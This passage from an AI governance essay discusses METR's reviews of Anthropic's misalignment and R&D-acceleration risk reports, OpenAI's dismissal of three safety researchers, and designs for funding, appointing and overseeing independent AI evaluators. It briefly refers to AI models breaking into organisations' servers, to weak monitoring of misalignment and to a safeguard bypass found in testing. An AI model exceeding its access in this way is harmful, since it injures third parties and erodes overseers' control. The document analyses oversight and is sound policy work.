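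The main danger is that companies will keep anything awkward secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. These reasons can overlap, since a discovery that helps a careless competitor move faster may also make the world less safe. This overlap is a good reason to let someone other than the company decide what stays secret.

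### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

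Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

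The review shows that an evaluator can criticise a company that controls its access, but can compel it to do little. By Bovens's definition METR was a forum, since it could question and judge, but the only consequence it could impose was embarrassment. Embarrassment can still have some effect. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public text accordingly.

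On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company supplied desks and equipment and could still require redactions. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

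METR had by then spent two months inside Anthropic studying a separate question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free for the work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

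This deeper access proved useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report expressed less certainty and described an overall speedup of more than two as plausible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

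The public saw much less than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. This right is worth copying because readers then at least know how much they are taking on trust.

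Readers who cannot see the evidence depend on METR's independence. Gyges (2026) considers that independence inadequate in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Barnes, one of the three reviewers, was also a candidate for scientific adviser to SAFA.

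Gyges is right about authority. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to judge. METR published unflattering findings, but nobody can know what a more independent reviewer would have added. Outside checking had at least one benefit that did not depend on METR's conclusions. While gathering test records to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search for break-ins had missed, and that set contained the fourth incident.

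### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later, according to *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

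OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the break-in. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR" was the job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI answered, without giving details, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

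Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company needs rules on confidential material, and inviting an evaluator does not allow every employee to share everything. But evaluators depend on employees to explain records and point them to others. If the company under investigation can decide afterwards which conversations broke the rules, cautious employees will say very little, and the evaluator may never know what it missed. The dismissed researchers feared that this was already happening at OpenAI.

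The dispute is therefore mainly evidence about access, while METR's work at Anthropic is more informative about independence. A formal right to enter the building is of little use unless the people inside are protected. An evaluation agreement could list in advance what staff may share, provide a secure channel for sharing it, and require that any alleged breach be referred to someone outside the company before a dismissal takes effect.

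### Paying and choosing evaluators

A levy would let an AI body pay evaluators so that they don't have to please a particular client. A separate fund should collect it, so that the people who write the tests do not also negotiate with the companies over money. The Accord's limit on each brand's share would not transfer, because if four developers pay for everything, at least one must pay a quarter or more. Long notice periods could partly replace the limit. If each developer owed $25 million a year and had to give two years' notice, a developer that gave notice would still owe $50 million, and the body would have time to find other money.

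A levy could fail if the developers agreed to keep it low, or if a developer that disliked its test results refused to join. It should not be charged per test, because that would give companies a reason to want fewer tests.

Central assignment of evaluators needs more adaptation. A clearinghouse independent of the developers could run it, but picking a new evaluator at random for every release would waste much of the 30 days. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment of Anthropic's research. A more practical approach would be to assign a team to one developer for a year or two, then move it to another, while a second team repeats a random sample of its tests.

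In the Gujarat trial, engineers could tell whose reading was wrong by measuring the same chimney again. But two honest teams may disagree about whether an AI model is deceptive, because the methods for testing this are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, since companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could verify. The clearinghouse could still check evaluators' competence by occasionally giving them a model in which it had planted a flaw. This would test whether they can find known problems, but not whether they would notice a new one.

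The pool of evaluators is also small. Besides METR, Anthropic was working with SecureBio and Accenture, and a choice among three organisations with different specialities could not be very random. Rules against social ties would shrink the pool further. Adding evaluators would reduce dependence on any one of them but give attackers more targets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. Attackers stole a key and used it to run public models at METR's expense, and later probed its systems without reaching internal data. METR believed that no sensitive information had leaked, but treated both as near misses. An evaluator with access to every leading developer would be a much more attractive target.

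### Appeals and complaints

An AI safety body could set up an independent panel to hear appeals from developers whose models fail a test and complaints from organisations whose servers a model has broken into, provided that the body's board could not dismiss panel members over a ruling. ISO's twelve weeks for a final appeal would be far too long. The panel would have to decide within days and keep the model off the market until it did. It could hear evidence in private if making it public would be dangerous, and publish only its decision.

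Developers would use such a panel far more than anyone else, since they would have the lawyers and the technical records. If they appealed every failed test, appeals could become a routine way around testing. Outsiders may not know that a model harmed them. Anthropic reported that it had notified everyone affected by its four incidents, but a complaints system would need to require such notice. It would also need to let employees and evaluators bring cases on behalf of people who don't know they were harmed.

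### The power to refuse

Governments could refuse to recognise a weak standard, much as the EU refuses accounting rules it dislikes. An agency could hold that power in the United States, probably under a statute, and other governments could decide for their own territory. Refusal would have to be quick and have consequences for the companies, such as the loss of a presumption of conformity like the one that harmonised standards carry in the EU.

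An agency without enough experts would probably approve whatever it received. In the United States, a president might also use the agency's power for political ends. Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. This would include the SEC, so a FINRA for AI would be less insulated from politics than FINRA was for most of its history.

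*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how President Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. A law could reduce the danger of the government punishing caution by letting the agency reject a standard as too weak, but not punish a company for doing more than the standard required.

### Contracts that outsiders can enforce

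AI companies can easily change their own safety commitments. The critic Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral promise to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A contract would have made the change harder, because another party would have had to agree.

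Under an AI version of the Accord, each developer could promise evaluators a fixed period of access, the right to publish their conclusions, and a deadline for repairing serious flaws. Arbitrators would enforce these promises. They would need to act within days and examine secret evidence. They would also need the power to order a company to disclose a finding or hold back a model, because a settlement of a few million dollars would do little to deter a frontier developer.

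The difficult part is finding someone to sign an agreement with AI companies. The unions in Bangladesh represented people who worked in the dangerous buildings. The likely victims of an AI failure have no such organisation, and big customers may prefer getting a new model to delaying it. Government buyers, hospital groups and companies like Hugging Face are better candidates, but none of them represents everyone at risk. Evaluators could enforce their own right of access, though they might hesitate to sue the company that grants it.

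A contract also binds only those who sign it, but separate agreements between each developer and its evaluators would carry less antitrust risk than a joint agreement among competitors to delay their products.

### Competing designs

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations would separate three jobs that SAFA might combine: writing the specifications that define a safe and tested model, building the shared testing infrastructure, and evaluating the models. AI companies could not fund the specifications but would fund the infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons. They compare companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis.

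This separation directly addresses capture, but neutral funding may be hard to find. A strict reading would exclude a foundation whose wealth came from AI shares, and even the public benefit fund to which Anthropic recently contributed stock. Governments could pay, but that would bring more political influence. The separation should not be complete, because people who write specifications need to see the evaluators' results to keep up with new models.

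*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, is closest to the lesson from Gujarat. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee auditors, help new ones enter the market and assign them to developers. Industry would pay through an opt-in fee. The proposal's great strength is that participating developers could no longer choose their auditor, but developers could avoid being audited by not opting in.

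Garcia and Siegel Singh chose this structure partly because recent Supreme Court decisions had weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Private auditors with their own reputations would give some protection from political pressure. But the clearinghouse would still be exposed to that pressure, and an official who controls assignments could send a lenient auditor to a favoured company.

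Gadinis would copy the accounting model rather than create a new agency. An independent board would write the standard, and auditors would check each developer against it. In this account, companies already have safety frameworks and outside testers but lack a written standard for the testers to apply. California had just registered inspectors, but Gadinis asked what standard they were supposed to apply.

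The accounting precedent is less independent of government than Gadinis suggests, since the IASB owed its design to public authorities, which also made its standards compulsory. SAFA's founders face no comparable demand from public authorities. Gadinis's board could produce a good standard but have no way to make a reluctant developer follow it.

California already has a compulsory but less demanding system. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. One purpose is to produce evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

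Like ISO/IEC 42001, SB 53 has the weakness that a company largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. But a published framework gives an evaluator something definite to check, which answers part of Cotra's complaint. Singer and the other writers still want California to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government gets enough information about incidents. The state's position is also insecure because, according to Mowshowitz, a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

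The report's list of contributors also shows how small this field is. After finishing their work on the report but before it was published, one writer moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI. Such moves are ordinary in a new field, but they make it harder to fill a board's public seats with people who know the subject and have no ties to the industry.

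Austin starts from the people missing from all these meetings and argues that AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. In one poll Austin cites, 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. In another, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. These polls show that the public wants outside control, but they do not show whether people would accept a private board with eight public members in place of law. They also cover only Americans.

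### Would only a public regulator be legitimate?

Austin's complaint leads to a more basic objection, that a private body has no right to decide what risks strangers must bear, however its board seats are allocated. Nobody elected the heads of AI companies, and they cannot give a board authority they do not have. Gyges makes a related point about enforcement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges replies that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

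Defenders of private bodies usually reply that governments lack the expertise and are too slow. The point about expertise has some merit. Singer and the other writers accept that AI companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, and the Council on Foreign Relations writers describe people who can test frontier models as the scarcest resource of all. But governments can hire such people. Gadinis mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal way around its safeguards, and published the result.

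The argument that private bodies act quickly is weaker, given how long ISO and the European standards bodies took to write their AI standards. Private bodies are fast when they are small and their members agree, but that is also when they are easiest to capture.

A public regulator for AI may be unavailable, or may be untrustworthy once it exists. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an institution can be legitimate despite its faults if no feasible alternative is clearly better. A private body with open procedures and independent evaluators could meet that standard while Congress does not act. It would no longer do so once a competent public regulator became feasible, particularly if the private body's founders had lobbied to prevent one.

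The objection is therefore right about the most important decision, how much danger the public should accept. Experts can show that a model has a 2 per cent chance of helping an attacker succeed, but their expertise doesn't settle whether 2 per cent is low enough. Private specialists can design the tests, run them and revise them every few months. An elected legislature, or an agency answerable to it, should set the limit and be able to stop a release that exceeds it.
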